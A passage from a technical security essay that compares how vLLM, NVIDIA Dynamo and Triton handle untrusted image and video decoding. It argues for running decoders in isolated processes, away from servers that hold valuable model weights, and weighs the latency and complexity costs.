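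vLLM's developers present this as a convenience for large deployments and for other companies' front ends, not as a security boundary. An operator could turn it into one by removing the preprocessing server's credentials and blocking its connections to everything except the engine's side. The engine's side would also have to check the data it receives as strictly as it would check raw pixels.

Dynamo has safer defaults. Operators have to turn on image and video input, and NVIDIA gives untrusted media as the reason. Dynamo can also decode pictures in the front end, away from the workers that hold the weights. But this feature is for balancing load between machines, and it has several exceptions that an attacker could use. In one mode, the front end does all the preprocessing unless the user attaches a label for caching the picture, in which case the worker processes the original file. An attacker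 could therefore choose where the decoder runs by adding or omitting the label.

The worker can also fall back to the original file when the transfer of processed data fails. This makes the service more reliable, but the worker then decodes the file on the machine that holds the weights. An isolated design has to let the request fail instead.

NVIDIA's other server, Triton, doesn't sandbox its backends, so the operator has to run the decoder in a separate program in front of the server. The big closed laboratories publish too little about their serving systems for outsiders to know whether they isolate their decoders. Google's guidelines for Chrome show that at least some of its engineers take the problem seriously, but the guidelines cover models in a browser, and Google may do something different in its data centres.

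### Delay and complexity

Few users would notice the delay from moving a picture out of a separate decoder, though the most common objection to such a decoder is that it makes the service slower and harder to run. Raw pixels are much larger than a compressed file, and the server has to move them between processes. If the machine copies memory at 10 GB a second, the 3,145,728 bytes of one picture take about 0.3 milliseconds. Over a network connection of 10 gigabits a second, they take about 2.5 milliseconds.

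Video takes longer to send. At the same speeds, 32 frames of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels take about 10 milliseconds within a machine and 81 between machines. Shrinking the frames to 512 by 512 pixels before sending them cuts both times to a quarter. If the model needs the larger frames, the operator can use a faster network or run the decoder in a microVM on the same machine as the model.

Complexity is the stronger part of the objection. Someone has to write the receiving code, keep enough decoding processes running, and find out why one has stopped. The researchers who sandboxed Firefox's libraries were experts and still made mistakes, but their task was harder because Firefox and its JPEG library constantly call each other while a picture is loading. A decoder that reads one file and returns one block of pixels has a far simpler boundary.

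Many large deployments already have some of this complexity. NVIDIA's *vLLM Local Deployment Examples* recommends media preprocessing in the front end as the baseline for serving images or video. An operator who already does this mainly needs to remove the front end's privileges and the fallbacks.

Running the decoder separately also makes it easier to update. In a standard vLLM installation, replacing a faulty copy of FFmpeg means restarting the server and reloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Separate decoding processes hold no weights, so the operator can replace them one by one within minutes of a fix while the model keeps running.

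Whether isolating decoders is worthwhile depends on what the server holds. Someone who runs a public model for a few colleagues has no secret weights to protect and can reasonably settle for a locked-down container and a short list of formats. A company whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train should isolate its decoders, starting with the video decoders, for which it has no memory-safe alternative.
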